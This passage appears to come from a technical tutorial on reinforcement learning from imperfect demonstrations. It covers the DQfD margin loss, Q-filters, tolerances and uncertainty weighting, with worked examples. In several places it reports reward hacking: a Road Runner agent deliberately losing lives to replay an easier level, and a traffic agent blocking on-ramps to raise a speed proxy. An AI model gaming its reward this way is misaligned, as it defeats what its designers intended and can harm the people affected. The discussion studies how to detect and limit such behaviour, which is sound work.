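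The remaining check tests the imitation loss directly by continuing two copies of a run from the same point partway through training, one unchanged and one with the demonstration weight set to zero. Both copies start from the same saved network, optimizer state and replay buffer, and both keep the demonstrations in the buffer, so they differ only in the loss. Comparing their returns under the task reward takes several pairs of runs, because a single pair can differ by chance.

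A branch, unlike the published ablation of DQfD, keeps the benefit of the margin loss from pre-training, so it tests only whether the loss is still useful.

The branch needs to run for a while. In the two-action problem, the better action makes up only 0.45% of the training samples, so after the switch the agent corrects its estimate for that action about 220 times more slowly than its estimate for the teacher's action. If the return stays flat at first, the agent may just have hardly tried the alternative. More random moves in both copies would shorten the wait. An early dip isn't conclusive either, since the returns of Skrynnik and colleagues' Lunar Lander agents fell before they rose.

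If the return rises and stays higher, the imitation loss was keeping the agent from earning more reward. If it falls and doesn't recover, the agent still depends on the demonstrations. Neither result shows that the reward is right. The return would also rise if the imitation loss had been keeping the agent from exploiting a flaw in the reward.

### Teacher errors and unfinished learning

A conflict that remains after these checks has four possible sources: the teacher made a mistake, the agent's value estimates are still wrong, the reward omits something the teacher takes into account, or the teacher had different information or abilities than the agent. More than one can apply to the same recording.

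When the teacher made a mistake, the agent should follow the reward. The best-known example comes from Go. *AI Finds A Way* (Dharna, Lu and colleagues, 2026), a collection of accounts of surprising behaviour by AI systems, describes a move that AlphaGo played against Lee Sedol in 2016. Go players learn to play a "shoulder hit" only on the third or fourth line from the edge. AlphaGo, which had started from a network trained on human moves, played one on the fifth. David Silver, one of its developers, recalled that professionals thought the operator had made an error. AlphaGo won the game, and human players have since adopted the idea.

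Silver also described how a later version, AlphaGo Zero, spent 40 days in self-play and rediscovered the standard corner sequences that people had refined over centuries, then replaced some of them with its own. The human players had been right about a good deal but wrong in particular places that nobody had identified.

In Go, it is easy to judge whether an agent was right to depart from human practice, because winning is the whole task and the reward captures it fully. We also can't use the collection by Dharna and colleagues to estimate how often such departures turn out well, because its 26 stories were selected. The stories do show that experts' surprise is weak evidence of an error by the agent.

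With other tasks, the designer can look for signs of a mistake in the recordings. A slip usually appears in some recordings and not others, and the teacher will often recognize it when shown the alternative. A habit is harder to identify, because a teacher would repeat the same action every time whether out of habit or for a good reason.

The teacher may also be right while the agent's critic is wrong, in which case the demonstration should stay for now. In the warehouse robot's Q-table, for example, the aisle had a value of 0 only because the robot had never tried it. If the environment can start from a chosen state, one can test the critic directly by forcing each of the two disputed actions many times, letting the agent continue with its current policy, and comparing the average returns with the critic's estimates.

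The more returns vary, the more trials it takes to compare two actions. If returns have a standard deviation of 5, then 200 trials of each action give the difference in average return a standard error of 0.5, which is small enough to detect a true difference of 1.25. With 20 trials each, the standard error would be about 1.6, which is too large to detect that difference reliably.

The test measures actions under the agent's current policy, so it can undervalue a good action that the agent can't yet follow up. For example, an agent that enters the aisle and then turns back will get a poor return even if entering was a good first move. A low measured return for the agent's alternative is therefore a reason to keep the demonstration for the time being and repeat the test once the agent can complete the alternative route. The repeat test should be scheduled for a set date, or at least after a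 set number of training steps, because the imitation loss will stay in place if nobody reviews it.

### Harms that the reward leaves out

Suppose the operator avoids the narrow aisle because robots sometimes scrape the shelves there, and repairs cost money. The reward of −1 per move doesn't include repair costs, so the detour is suboptimal under that reward, even though the demonstrations are better guidance than the reward.

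If the designer can name the harm and measure it, the best response is to correct the reward. A sensor that detects contact with a shelf would allow a penalty for each scrape, and the agent could then learn to use the aisle carefully. The designer must also recompute the rewards stored with the demonstrations and with the agent's own experience, because otherwise the agent would still be trained on the old task. If the harm is hard to measure or only suspected, the designer can instead keep the agent near the demonstrated behaviour.

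It can be difficult to tell whether an operator is avoiding a harm that the reward omits or just following a habit. The obvious step is to ask the operator, although people can't always explain what they do. Another is to collect data in a changed environment. *Invariance in Policy Optimisation and Partial Identifiability in Reward Learning* (2022) proves that two sources of data about a hidden reward leave less ambiguity together than either does alone, provided that neither source already rules out everything the other does. Most sources recorded in a single environment leave similar ambiguities, so the paper suggests collecting data in several.

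In the warehouse, that would mean recording the same operator in a building with a wider aisle. If the operator still drives round the outside, the reason is probably habit. If they take the wider aisle, they were avoiding the original one because it was narrow, and the reward needs a term for whatever risk a narrow aisle creates.

### Teachers with other information or tighter limits

A teacher may act well by using information that the agent lacks, as Hester and colleagues suspected of their human player. For example, an operator may see from the start whether a pallet is blocking the aisle, while the robot can't. The operator goes round when the aisle is blocked and drives through when it is clear. The robot observes the same state in both cases, so the recorded actions seem inconsistent.

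If the robot tries the aisle and finds it blocked halfway, it has to come back and take the long route, making 14 moves in total for a return of −7.71. The return is −3.44 if the aisle is clear and −6.51 if the robot takes the long route from the start. A robot that remembers what it found should therefore try the aisle unless the chance of a blockage is above about 72%. Below that level, copying the operator's left turn would be wrong, even though the operator was right every time.

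The better remedy is to give the robot the missing information. If the aisle is blocked half the time, a robot that can see the pallet averages −4.98, while one that can't averages −5.58 at best. Reweighting the demonstrations can't close that gap, because a robot that can't see the pallet can't tell which demonstrations apply.

Physical limits create a different mismatch. *When a Robot Is More Capable than a Human* (Li, Jain and colleagues, 2025) studies teachers who know how to do a task but can't use all of the robot's movements. In one example, a joystick moves a robotic arm along one axis at a time. The person has to switch between axes, which makes the motion slow and segmented, although the arm could move along all of them at once.

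One method ignores the teacher's actions and learns from the states the teacher passes through. A network learns to estimate how close each state is to the goal, with target values that shrink by a constant factor for each step before the end of a demonstration. The agent earns reward for moving to states with higher estimates, whichever actions it takes. When the agent's own path runs between two states with reliable estimates, the method fills in values for the states between them that no teacher visited.

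In a small grid, the demonstrations used only horizontal and vertical moves, along the top row and down the last column, although the agent could also move diagonally. The method found the diagonal shortcut, but the imitation and inverse reinforcement learning methods that Li and colleagues compared it with did not. On a real robotic arm, the method's policy picked up and placed an object in 12 seconds, compared with 100 seconds for behaviour cloning.

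Li and colleagues' agent is not given a task reward, so it has to infer one, and the method applies only to tasks with a definite goal state. A fixed reward for speed already favors the faster movements. The useful lesson for an agent with such a reward is to keep the demonstrations as a guide to which states lead to the goal, and to drop any loss that penalizes it for departing from the teacher's actions.

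Some limits, however, exist for a good reason. In their simulated tasks, Li and colleagues restricted the teacher to as little as a twentieth of the robot's range of action, to mimic demonstrations that people record at low speed for safety and reliability. If the low speed protects the arm or the people near it, the reward leaves out a harm and the agent should not simply go faster. To tell whether the slowness was a choice, a designer can ask whether the teacher would still have moved that way with a better controller.

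### Road Runner as a test case

In Road Runner, the highest-scoring agents play in a way that people don't. *OCAtari* (2023) describes the goal of the game as outrunning Wile E. Coyote. Points come from eating seeds and steel shot and from destroying the coyote, so a player can collect them without getting far in the race. *Trial without Error* (2017) describes an exploit in which the agent deliberately loses a life at a precise moment to replay part of the first level, where it earns more than on the second level, which it has not mastered.

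Rescaling didn't create this conflict, which also appears in actual game points. The human's best game scored 20,200, while DQfD averaged 50,200 and the agent without demonstrations averaged 51,688. The second agent's result also shows that the reward alone can lead to scores this high. DQfD was ahead for the first 36 million steps and level with the other agent afterwards, so its demonstrations mainly affected how soon it reached a high score. Its final score suggests that it learned an exploit too.

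So a demonstration loss doesn't always keep an agent to human behaviour. The full margin loss was still active, on recordings that contained no such exploit, and it didn't prevent the result. The set of recordings for this game was also the smallest of the 42, so it probably didn't cover most of what the agent saw.

If the task is to score points, the human was a suboptimal teacher and the agent's behavior is correct. Atari researchers generally take this view, and Hester and colleagues count Road Runner among the games in which DQfD beat its best demonstration. If the task is to win the race, the reward lacks a penalty for losing a life. The designer could add one or change the rules for ending an episode. In Montezuma's Revenge, the agent in *First return, then explore* learned to sacrifice lives to get past hazards. An emulator bug stopped an agent on its last life from reaching the next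 level, so the researchers ended each episode at the first death.

The agent's estimates may also be at fault. *Trial without Error* calls the exploit a *local optimum*, meaning that small changes to the policy make it worse, although a very different policy would be better. An agent that mastered the second level might earn more points than one that keeps returning to the first. If so, the exploit is a mistake even when judged only by points, and demonstrations of good play on the second level would help.

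The scores aren't enough to determine which of these accounts is right, because the first two depend on what the designer wanted from the agent, and a reward that counts only points doesn't capture that.

### Whether the reward defines the task

One position is that the reward defines the task. The designer chose it, and other people can read, test and change it. A recording doesn't include the teacher's reasons, so an agent that defers to its teacher will copy slips and habits along with good judgement. If demonstrations took precedence whenever they conflicted with the reward, no agent could count as better than its teacher, and AlphaGo's move would have been an error by definition. Dharna and colleagues argue that reward-driven methods can discover new knowledge because they favour high returns even when no human has played that way.

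On this view, an exploit is a fault in the reward, and the designer should fix it by changing the reward. Others can inspect that change, whereas a demonstration loss leaves the designer's doubts about the reward implicit in a training coefficient.

The designer often learns about the fault only after the agent has found it. In a simulator, this wastes some computing time, but on a real machine the consequences can be much worse. Dharna and colleagues stress that the same optimization produces both breakthroughs and exploits, so a high return alone doesn't show which one the agent has found.

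The opposing position is that a written reward is only evidence of what its designer wants. Hadfield-Menell, Milli and colleagues (2017), in *Inverse Reward Design*, treat it as "an observation about the intended reward, rather than the definition". Designers usually adjust a reward until the agent behaves well in some set of training situations, so the finished reward is good evidence of what they want in those situations but weak evidence elsewhere.

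They turn this into a probability model. Let $w^*$ be the intended reward, $\tilde w$ the written one and $\tilde M$ the environment the designer had in mind. A designer is more likely to write a reward that leads to behaviour with a high intended return in that environment:

$$P(\tilde w \mid w^*, \tilde M) \propto \exp\left(\beta \times \text{intended return of the behaviour that } \tilde w \text{ produces in } \tilde M\right)$$

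The parameter $\beta$ measures how good the designer is at writing a reward that leads to good behaviour in training. Given the written reward, Bayes' rule then yields a probability distribution over the rewards the designer may have intended. If two rewards would have produced the same behaviour in training, the agent can't tell which of them the designer meant.

In a test by Hadfield-Menell and colleagues, a designer writes a reward for a robot that crosses dirt and grass, and the robot later meets lava. The training map contains no lava, so the written reward gives no information about it. A robot that takes the reward literally may drive straight through. Their robot samples several possible rewards and plans for the worst of them, which leads it to avoid the lava. They note that the same caution would also make it avoid an unfamiliar pot of gold. The method had more trouble when the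 robot saw the terrain only through a classifier, and it assumes a simple form of reward.

One of their approximations converts the written reward into demonstrations. It works out how an agent would behave under that reward in the training environment, then treats that behaviour as if an expert had demonstrated it $\beta$ times. The reward and the original demonstrations are then both evidence about what someone wants, and either can be wrong.

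When two such signals strongly support different rewards, at least one must be wrong. Krasheninnikov, Shah and van Hoof (2021) argue in *Combining reward information from multiple sources* that the agent should then become less certain about the reward and keep its options open until it can learn more.

Their example is an assistant that books flights for Alice. She can take a 9-hour flight for \$1, a 5-hour flight for \$2, a 2-hour flight for \$6 or a 1-hour flight for \$9. Alice asks for the shortest flight, but she has usually bought cheap ones. The researchers represent her request by a reward that counts an hour as nine times as bad as a dollar, and her past choices by a reward with the weights reversed. The \$9 flight scores highest under the first reward, and the \$1 flight scores highest under the second.

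Adding the two rewards together selects the \$2 flight, which is not the best choice under either one. It also gives the assistant a definite answer, and so no reason to ask Alice. Adding an imitation loss to a reinforcement learning loss has a similar weakness, because the sum can lead to a compromise that nobody asked for without showing that the two signals disagree. Krasheninnikov and colleagues would have the assistant treat every flight as possibly the one Alice wants and check with her.

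They also tested their method in a simulated kitchen where one reward favoured cake and the other toast. Both start from dough, so the sensible course was to make dough and then stop. Their method let one reward overwhelm the other less often than the alternatives did, though it occasionally did nothing. It formally guarantees only that following any of the rewards it considers possible is no worse than following the worse of the two original rewards. The experiments used only this toy environment and two reward functions. For future work, they suggest replacing one of the reward functions with a policy learned by imitation.

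### Staying near a reference policy

Laidlaw, Singhal and Dragan (2024), in *Correlated Proxies*, give a more practical version of the second position. They call a written reward a *proxy* if it correlates with the intended reward over the states and actions of some reference policy. *Reward hacking* occurs when an agent that optimizes the proxy gets a lower intended return than the reference policy. The teacher's behaviour is a natural choice of reference policy.

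In their traffic simulation, a few automated cars drive among many human ones. The intended reward favors a short total commute, and the proxy is average speed. In ordinary human driving, higher average speed is correlated with shorter commutes. An agent trained only on average speed learned to block the on-ramps, so highway traffic moved freely while cars on the ramps never got on. Its return under the intended reward was −57,380, compared with −2,280 for the model of human driving.

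Their main theorem bounds how badly this can go. Let $\pi_0$ be the reference policy, $R$ the intended reward, $\tilde R$ the proxy and $r$ their correlation under $\pi_0$. $J$ is the normalized return, and each $\sigma$ is the standard deviation of a reward under $\pi_0$. Then

$$\frac{J(\pi,R) - J(\pi_0,R)}{\sigma_R} \;\geq\; \frac{1}{r}\left(\frac{J(\pi,\tilde R) - J(\pi_0,\tilde R)}{\sigma_{\tilde R}} - \sqrt{(1-r^2)\,\chi^2}\right)$$

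$\chi^2$ measures how far the new policy's visits to states and actions depart from those of the reference policy. If the correlation is 0.8 and a policy improves the proxy by one standard deviation, the intended reward must improve by at least 0.5 standard deviations when $\chi^2$ is 1. When $\chi^2$ is 4, the lower bound is −0.25, so improvement is no longer guaranteed.

Penalizing this distance raised the intended return in the traffic simulation to −1,150, close to the −930 of an agent trained on the intended reward. But Laidlaw and colleagues report each method with its best penalty strength, and picking the best requires the intended reward, which a designer with only a proxy doesn't have. They found, though, that this kind of penalty worked over a fairly wide range of strengths.

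The distance has to account for the states the agent reaches. Laidlaw and colleagues prove that penalties on action choices alone can almost never give such a bound. In a simulation of insulin dosing, a policy that gave only slightly less insulin than the reference at each moment led to glucose levels far outside the healthy range. Training with a penalty on actions did not improve on the reference policy there, but training with a penalty on visited states and actions did. Behaviour cloning and the margin loss both compare actions in recorded states, so the theorem does not justify using either one.

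Staying close to the reference policy can also rule out good actions, because the bound holds only if the agent never takes an action that the reference policy never takes. The warehouse operator never enters the aisle, so the theorem gives no guarantee for an agent that does, whether the aisle is a harmless shortcut or a way to wreck the shelves. A rule that excluded every unfamiliar exploit would also exclude AlphaGo's fifth-line move if no human would ever have played it.

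Under both positions, the designer should correct a reward known to be wrong. The positions differ on what the agent should do before anyone knows whether the reward is wrong, and the answer depends on how complete the reward is and how much harm a mistake would do. An agent playing Go should follow the reward by default, while one dosing insulin should keep to established practice unless evidence supports departing from it.

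### Estimating the risk of an omitted harm

A small calculation makes the choice more concrete. Suppose an exploit scores 10 under the written reward and the demonstrated play scores 6. With probability $p$, the reward omits a harm worth 20 that the exploit causes and the demonstrated play avoids. The expected value of the exploit is then

$$10 - 20p$$

which is below 6 when $p$ is greater than 0.2. In general, the demonstration is better when $p$ exceeds the exploit's advantage divided by the size of the harm. A harm worth less than 4 could never justify the demonstrated play here, and a harm worth 400 would justify it at a probability of just over 1%.

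The designer may be able to find out whether the harm is real before choosing. A designer who knew for certain would take the exploit if it were harmless and the demonstrated play otherwise, averaging $10 - 4p$ points. At $p = 0.2$ that is 9.2, compared with 6 for either choice made without investigating, so an investigation is worth up to 3.2 points. It is worth less on either side of that threshold, for example up to 1.6 points at $p = 0.1$ and 2 at $p = 0.5$.

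A designer who plans for the worst case would choose differently. The exploit's worst outcome is −10, so this designer would follow the demonstrated play if that outcome had any chance of occurring. This rule suits cases where the harm would be irreparable, but it would exclude nearly every improvement on the teacher.

An agent with a fixed reward can't make this judgement. The harm never appears in its rewards, so it can't learn from experience to expect harm. In effect, it trains with $p$ equal to zero. Adding DQfD's margin loss doesn't supply an estimate of $p$, and the limit of about 5.6 in the two-action problem doesn't depend on $p$. With rewards of 10 and 6, the agent would keep the demonstrated play whether $p$ was 0 or 0.9. If the exploit scored 12, the agent could switch to it, again regardless of $p$.

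The designer therefore has to supply the estimate, and can question the teachers, watch the exploit and look at past accidents to form it. The designer can then build the estimate into the reward, because, as Hadfield-Menell and colleagues point out, maximizing the expected return over several possible rewards is the same as maximizing the return under their average. A designer who puts $p$ at 0.3 can subtract 6 from the exploit's reward, leaving 4. The agent will then prefer the demonstrated play even without an imitation loss.

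## Filtering demonstrations by estimated value

Even when a designer trusts the reward, the agent has to learn from the teacher's good actions without copying the teacher's mistakes. Labelling every mistake by hand is rarely practical, so the *Q-filter* uses the agent's own critic to decide which actions to imitate. In each demonstrated state, the agent imitates the teacher only if the critic assigns a higher value to the teacher's action than to the agent's own action.

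### How the filter works

Nair, McGrew and colleagues introduced the Q-filter in *Overcoming Exploration in Reinforcement Learning with Demonstrations*. They built it on DDPG (deep deterministic policy gradients), an actor-critic algorithm for actions that consist of continuous numbers, such as how far to move a gripper in each direction. There are infinitely many such actions, so the agent can't compare them all as deep Q-learning does. Instead, the actor outputs one action $\pi(s)$ for each state, and the critic trains on the TD loss with the target

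$$y = r + \gamma\, Q(s', \pi(s'))$$

The actor's own choice takes the place of the maximum over actions. The actor then adjusts its parameters in whatever direction raises $Q(s, \pi(s))$.

A separate buffer holds the demonstrations. Every update draws 128 demonstrated steps and 1,024 of the agent's own, and both networks train on all of them. The actor also receives a behaviour cloning loss on the demonstrated steps:

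$$L_{BC} = \sum_{i=1}^{128} \left\|\pi(s_i) - a_i\right\|^2 \; \mathbb{1}\left[Q(s_i, a_i) > Q(s_i, \pi(s_i))\right]$$

The last factor is the filter, which equals 1 if the critic assigns a higher value to the teacher's action $a_i$ than to the actor's, and 0 otherwise. When it is 0, the step adds nothing to the cloning loss but still trains the critic.

Nair and colleagues weighted the reinforcement learning term by 0.001 and the cloning loss by 1/128. In some of their tasks, the robot receives −1 per step until the object reaches its goal, so with their discount of 0.98, Q-values lie between −50 and 0. If the actor moved 0.1 away from the teacher's action in every demonstrated state, the weighted cloning loss without the filter would rise by 0.01, and the average Q-value would have to rise by 10 to offset this. A move of 0.01 would require a rise of only 0.1. Without the filter, the actor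 could therefore make small corrections to the teacher's actions but hardly any large ones.

*Proximal Action Replacement for Behavior Cloning Actor-Critic in Offline Reinforcement Learning* (2026) includes a toy experiment on this kind of compromise. An action is a pair of numbers, the best action is (0, 0), and the value falls with the squared distance from it. The 10,000 recorded actions are scattered around (2, 2) with a standard deviation of 1 in each direction. All three forms of cloning loss tested left the policy between the recorded actions and the best one.

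A Q-filter with an exact critic would remove the compromise here, because it would pass only recorded actions that are closer than the actor's own to the best action, (0, 0). About 5% of the recorded actions would pass with the actor at (1, 1), and about 0.3% with the actor at a distance of 0.5 from (0, 0). Every action that passed would pull the actor closer to the best one, and the pull would fade as the actor improved, so no one would have to choose a schedule for reducing it.

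### Stacking blocks with imperfect demonstrations

The main test used a simulated robot arm that had to stack up to six blocks. One block started in position, so a tower of six took five pick-and-place moves. A person in virtual reality recorded 100 demonstrations, some of which included dropped blocks. The researchers had already rejected more than half of the recordings because the tower fell when the person released a block, so the agent did not train on the worst errors.

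All the reinforcement learning methods in the table use *hindsight experience replay* (HER), which stores each episode twice, once with the intended goal and once as if the final state had been the goal. A "sparse" reward is given only when every block is in place, while a "step" reward increases with each block placed. With "resets", some episodes start from states in the demonstrations.

| Task | Q-filter | Q-filter and resets | Cloning only | HER without demonstrations | Cloning, then HER |
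|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 blocks, sparse | 99% | 97% | 65% | 0% | 65% |
| 3 blocks, sparse | 99% | 89% | 1% | 0% | 1% |
| 4 blocks, sparse | 1% | 54% | – | – | – |
| 4 blocks, step | 91% | 73% | 0% | 0% | 0% |
| 5 blocks, step | 49% | 50% | – | – | – |
| 6 blocks, step | 4% | 32% | – | – | – |

Each figure is the median across runs of the best success rate each run reached, so it measures peak, not final, performance. Each method had five runs for three blocks, two for four and five blocks, and only one for six.

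The table compares whole methods. To isolate the filter's effect, Nair and colleagues also trained agents with an unfiltered cloning loss. These agents learned more slowly than those trained with the filter on three blocks, but results on longer tasks were mixed. The researchers suggest that the step reward gives a stronger signal, so the agent relies less on the demonstrations and their faults do less harm. With one or two runs per method, chance could also explain the pattern.

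Removing the cloning loss altogether did more harm, even though the demonstrations stayed in the buffer. The agent took about twice as long to learn to stack three blocks, and it never succeeded with four. In the four-block task, it learned to add one block and then stopped adding more, because another attempt could knock over blocks already earning reward.

Stopping can be reasonable for a clumsy agent. Suppose two blocks each earn a point per step, a third would earn one more, and a failed attempt knocks down both. Trying to add the third block raises the expected reward only if the attempt succeeds more than two times in three, so a teacher who succeeds nine times in ten should go on, while an agent that succeeds half the time should stop. But an agent that always stops never gets the practice it needs, so the cloning loss helped by pushing it to keep trying.

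In another task, the arm had to strike a puck so that it slid to a target out of reach. Only 7 of the 100 demonstrations hit the target, yet the agent learned about twice as fast as one without demonstrations. Hindsight replay helps explain this. It counts a puck that stops in the wrong place as a success for that place, so the 93 misses still provide useful rewards. Nair and colleagues report no unfiltered run on this task, so we can't tell how much the filter contributed.

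Better evidence for the filter comes from demonstrations with one large, consistent fault. In *SCAPE*, Kim, Niekum and Deshpande (2021) trained a gripper to move a breakable block. Their 25 demonstrations used a command to close the gripper fully, regardless of how fragile the block was, while the task reward penalized force. Agents that cloned the demonstrations without a filter consistently broke the block while exploring, whereas agents with the filter learned to handle it safely. A critic should easily detect a fault that reduces reward this much.

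Even so, Kim, Niekum and Deshpande found the filter unsatisfactory by itself. They report that its yes-or-no switching made the gradients oscillate, which delayed convergence, and that overestimated Q-values made subtle differences between actions hard to detect. To address this, they had the agent stop imitating the teacher once it succeeded in 65% of episodes, and imitate its own past actions from then on. This raised the average success rate and reduced the variation between runs.

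### When the critic chooses the wrong action

A critic with random initial weights cannot reliably indicate which action is better. Nair and colleagues did not pre-train their agent, so its first filter decisions were arbitrary. In the last column of the stacking table, the actor had already learned to copy the teacher, but following the untrained critic's gradients destroyed what it had learned within the first epoch. The researchers also tried training the critic on replay data beforehand, but this failed because that data included none of the actor's own behaviour.

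Training reduces the errors but doesn't remove them. Suppose the teacher's action is truly better by 0.1, and the critic's estimates of the two actions have independent errors with a standard deviation of 0.2. The difference between the errors then has a standard deviation of $\sqrt{0.2^2 + 0.2^2} \approx 0.28$, and the filter rejects the better action with probability

$$\Phi\left(\frac{-0.1}{0.28}\right) \approx 0.36$$

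where $\Phi$ is the cumulative normal distribution. If the true gap were 0.5, the filter would be wrong only about 4% of the time. It is therefore reliable for costly mistakes, such as crushing a block, and close to a coin toss for small ones.

Assuming independent errors is also optimistic. The actor searches for actions that the critic rates highly, and some of those ratings are high only because the critic is wrong. Suppose the actor takes the action with the highest estimate among ten equally good ones. With the same errors as before, the critic will overrate that action by about 0.31 on average. If a teacher's action is truly better by 0.1, the filter will still reject it about 81% of the time, so it will stop accepting useful demonstrations too early.

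The critic has also been trained on the outcome of the teacher's action, whereas the actor may propose an action that has never been tried. *QF3* (2026), an algorithm that trains an actor on a buffer of recorded actions, therefore uses the critic's gradient only near a recorded action, where the critic's estimates are most reliable. When the actor's action is further away, *QF3* drops that gradient, and an imitation loss pulls the actor back toward the recorded action. A Q-filter would instead stop imitating whenever the critic rated the actor's action higher, however unfamiliar that action was.

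Even with an accurate critic, the filter can reject a good action, because the critic gives a low value to an action that the agent can't yet follow up. The filter therefore can't distinguish a teacher's mistake from a skill the agent has yet to learn. In the stacking example, it would switch off the cloning loss for reaching for the next block, even though a clumsy agent would improve by practising that step. This may have contributed to the mixed results on tall towers, but Nair and colleagues don't suggest it.

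If the filter wrongly rejects the teacher's action, the agent tries its own action, gets poor rewards and lowers its estimate of that action's value, so the filter accepts the teacher's action again. The error can last longer when the filter wrongly accepts the teacher's action, as it does in lock-in, especially if the better action is far from anything the agent tries at random.

A designer can watch for both problems by logging the share of demonstrated steps that pass the filter. If the share collapses while the agent still performs badly, the filter may have started rejecting demonstrations too early. If the share stays high after returns level off, it is worth running forced trials of the disputed actions.

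### Tolerances and probabilities

A simple correction is to require stronger evidence before the agent ignores its teacher. Rigter, Lacerda and Hawes (2020), in *A Framework for Learning from Demonstration with Minimal Human Effort*, studied robots that can ask a person to take over. They kept the cloning loss on whenever

$$Q(s_i, a_i) > Q(s_i, \pi(s_i)) - \epsilon\,\left|Q(s_i, \pi(s_i))\right|$$

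Setting $\epsilon = 0$ gives the ordinary filter. If $\epsilon$ is 0.02 and the agent's action has a value of 10, the teacher's action is still cloned as long as its value is at least 9.8. The experiments used 0.02 in simulation and 0.1 on a real robot that had to drive through a partly closed door.

Rigter and colleagues tested the effect on a simulated arm that pushed blocks, with 120 human demonstrations and five runs per method. With $\epsilon = 0$, the filter removed most of the demonstration data from the cloning loss, and the agent learned more slowly. The demonstrations all came from successful episodes, so although some of the actions were surely imperfect, the filter was probably discarding many good ones while the agent was still learning the task.

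In the earlier example with independent errors, a tolerance of 0.2 cuts the chance of rejecting a teacher's action that is better by 0.1 from 36% to about 14%, but it also raises the chance of imitating one that is worse by 0.1 from 36% to about 64%. Rigter and colleagues suggest starting with a large $\epsilon$ and reducing it gradually, which would favour the teacher while the critic is unreliable.

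Their tolerance is also proportional to the size of the Q-value. It is 0.2 when the agent's action is worth 10, 0.02 when it is worth 1, and zero when it is worth 0. Adding a constant to every reward can therefore change which demonstrations pass, even in a fixed-length task, where the constant doesn't change the best policy. A tolerance based on the critic's typical error would avoid this.

Zhu, Hepburn and colleagues (2025), in *Uncertainty-Based Smooth Policy Regularisation for Reinforcement Learning with Few Demonstrations*, estimate that error by training several critics and measuring how much they disagree. They fault the ordinary Q-filter for ignoring uncertainty and for turning a close comparison into a yes or a no. Their method, SPReD, multiplies the cloning loss for each demonstrated step by a weight between 0 and 1. In one version the weight is the estimated probability that the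 teacher's action is better:

$$p = \Phi\left(\frac{\hat Q(s_i, a_i) - \hat Q(s_i, \pi(s_i))}{\sqrt{\hat\sigma_d^2 + \hat\sigma^2}}\right)$$

Here $\hat Q$ is the average estimate across the critics, and $\hat\sigma_d$ and $\hat\sigma$ are the spreads of their estimates for the teacher's and the agent's actions. If the average estimate for the teacher's action is 0.1 higher than for the agent's and both spreads are 0.2, the weight is about 0.64. Early in training, when the critics' estimates differ widely, the weights stay near 0.5.

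Suppose noise makes a binary filter accept a step 64% of the time. Its average effect on the actor is the same as that of a constant weight of 0.64, but the filter switches between full imitation and none. A constant weight removes the noise this switching adds, so Zhu and colleagues derive a lower gradient variance for their method than for the binary filter.

The probability never reaches zero, so the agent keeps giving some weight to imitating slightly worse actions. If its own action has an estimated value 0.1 higher than the teacher's and the spreads are 0.2, the teacher's action still has a weight of 0.36. With spreads of 0.05, the weight falls to about 0.08. A second version of SPReD instead uses the weight $e^{A/\beta} - 1$, limited to between 0 and 1, where $A$ is the teacher's average lead and $\beta$ grows with the spread of the estimates. This weight is zero whenever the agent's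 action has the higher average, and reaches 1 when the teacher's lead is about 0.69$\beta$.

Zhu and colleagues tested SPReD on eight simulated robot tasks. The largest gain they reported was in block stacking, where SPReD reached a success rate of 0.920, compared with 0.064 for an existing method after the same number of steps. But using several critics helps only with errors that the critics don't share. SPReD trains its actor to maximize the average of the critics' estimates, so the actor can still learn actions whose value every critic overestimates. The critics' estimates would then be close together, and the weight on a good demonstration would fall towards zero.

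A yes-or-no rule has the practical benefit of not depending on the scale of the rewards. *MARL-GPT* (2026), a model for tasks with several agents, tried a related filter that reinforces only actions with a positive *advantage*, meaning actions the critic rates above the policy's average. Performance was nearly the same as with the original actor loss, but the actor's learning-rate coefficient was easier to choose because the size of the Q-values no longer affected the update.

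### Filtering a margin loss with the values it trains

In Nair and colleagues' design, the cloning loss trains the actor, while the critic used for the filter learns from rewards. Deep Q-learning has only one set of values, so if a designer adds a Q-filter to a margin loss, the loss changes the same values that determine whether it applies, and the check can become circular.

Zhang, Peng and colleagues (2025), in *Bootstrapping Reinforcement Learning with Sub-optimal Policies for Autonomous Driving*, combined the two in this way. They applied a margin loss, with a margin of 1, only if

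$$Q(s, a_E) \geq \max_a Q(s, a)$$

where $a_E$ is the teacher's action. The loss therefore applies only where the teacher's action already has the highest estimate.

In the two-action example, the filter corrects the agent's value estimates only if the agent already prefers the better action. In the locked outcome, the margin loss had lowered the better action's estimated value to −0.29, below the teacher's action at 0.51. The filter therefore keeps applying the loss, and the agent remains stuck. In the other outcome, the agent already valued the better action at 0.97 and the teacher's at 0.74, so the filter removes the loss and the estimates move to their true values of 1.0 and 0.5.

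The filter can also disable the margin loss in cases where the loss would help. Without that loss, the warehouse robot's Q-table ranked the untried aisle above the operator's left turn. If a designer then added the filtered loss, the filter would reject the left turn and leave the aisle's unsupported value unchanged.

Using a separate critic for the filter, trained only on the TD loss, would keep the imitation loss from affecting the filter's value estimates. In the two-action example, this critic would slowly learn from the agent's occasional random moves that the better action gives a reward of 1.0, and the filter would then turn off the margin loss for the worse, demonstrated action. The critic would have no such evidence during pre-training, so the designer should leave the margin loss unfiltered until the agent begins to act.

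Zhang and colleagues tested their combination on a simulated highway. Two slow vehicles box in the agent's car, and a simple rule-based controller demonstrates how to escape by dropping back, changing lanes and overtaking. The agent chose among nine combinations of steering and acceleration and had 200 recorded episodes. For comparison, the researchers replaced the filtered margin loss with a bonus of 2 added to the reward of every demonstrated action. With the bonus, the agent did better during training on all four measures (escape rate, reward, speed and distance).

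One likely reason is that the car must slow down before it can escape. An agent trained without demonstrations learned to follow the slow vehicles and never escaped in testing, which suggests that its critic assigned a higher value to following than to dropping back. In states where the critic ranks the actions this way, the filter switches off the margin loss, while the bonus still raises the value of the demonstrated actions. The discount factor of 0.8 makes the ranking harder to correct, because at two decisions per second, a reward five seconds away counts for only about 11% of its size.

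This explanation is untested because Zhang and colleagues report no run with an unfiltered margin loss, so the filter may have helped or hurt. The bonus also changes the reward that the agent trains on, so it isn't a neutral comparison. Their final system used the bonus and not the filter. It escaped in every test and earned 44.92 points, compared with the controller's 24.70.

### A filter compared with a gradual reduction

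A designer can also reduce the imitation loss on a fixed schedule instead of using the critic to decide when to stop imitating. In *Learning Complicated Manipulation Skills via Deterministic Policy with Limited Demonstrations*, Liu, Tan and colleagues (2023) compared these options with an algorithm called TD3fG, which first trains a network, the *generator*, to copy 100 demonstrations of mixed quality. The actor then imitates the generator's actions, with a weight that falls steadily to zero while the weight on the critic's values rises.

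The researchers also trained a version with a Q-filter in place of the schedule. The table gives the total reward on three simulated walking tasks, along with results for TD3, the underlying algorithm, without demonstrations.

| Task | Gradual reduction | Q-filter | No demonstrations |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ant | 4,704.44 | 1,809.60 | 2,375.99 |
| HalfCheetah | 7,601.85 | 1,631.40 | 5,102.00 |
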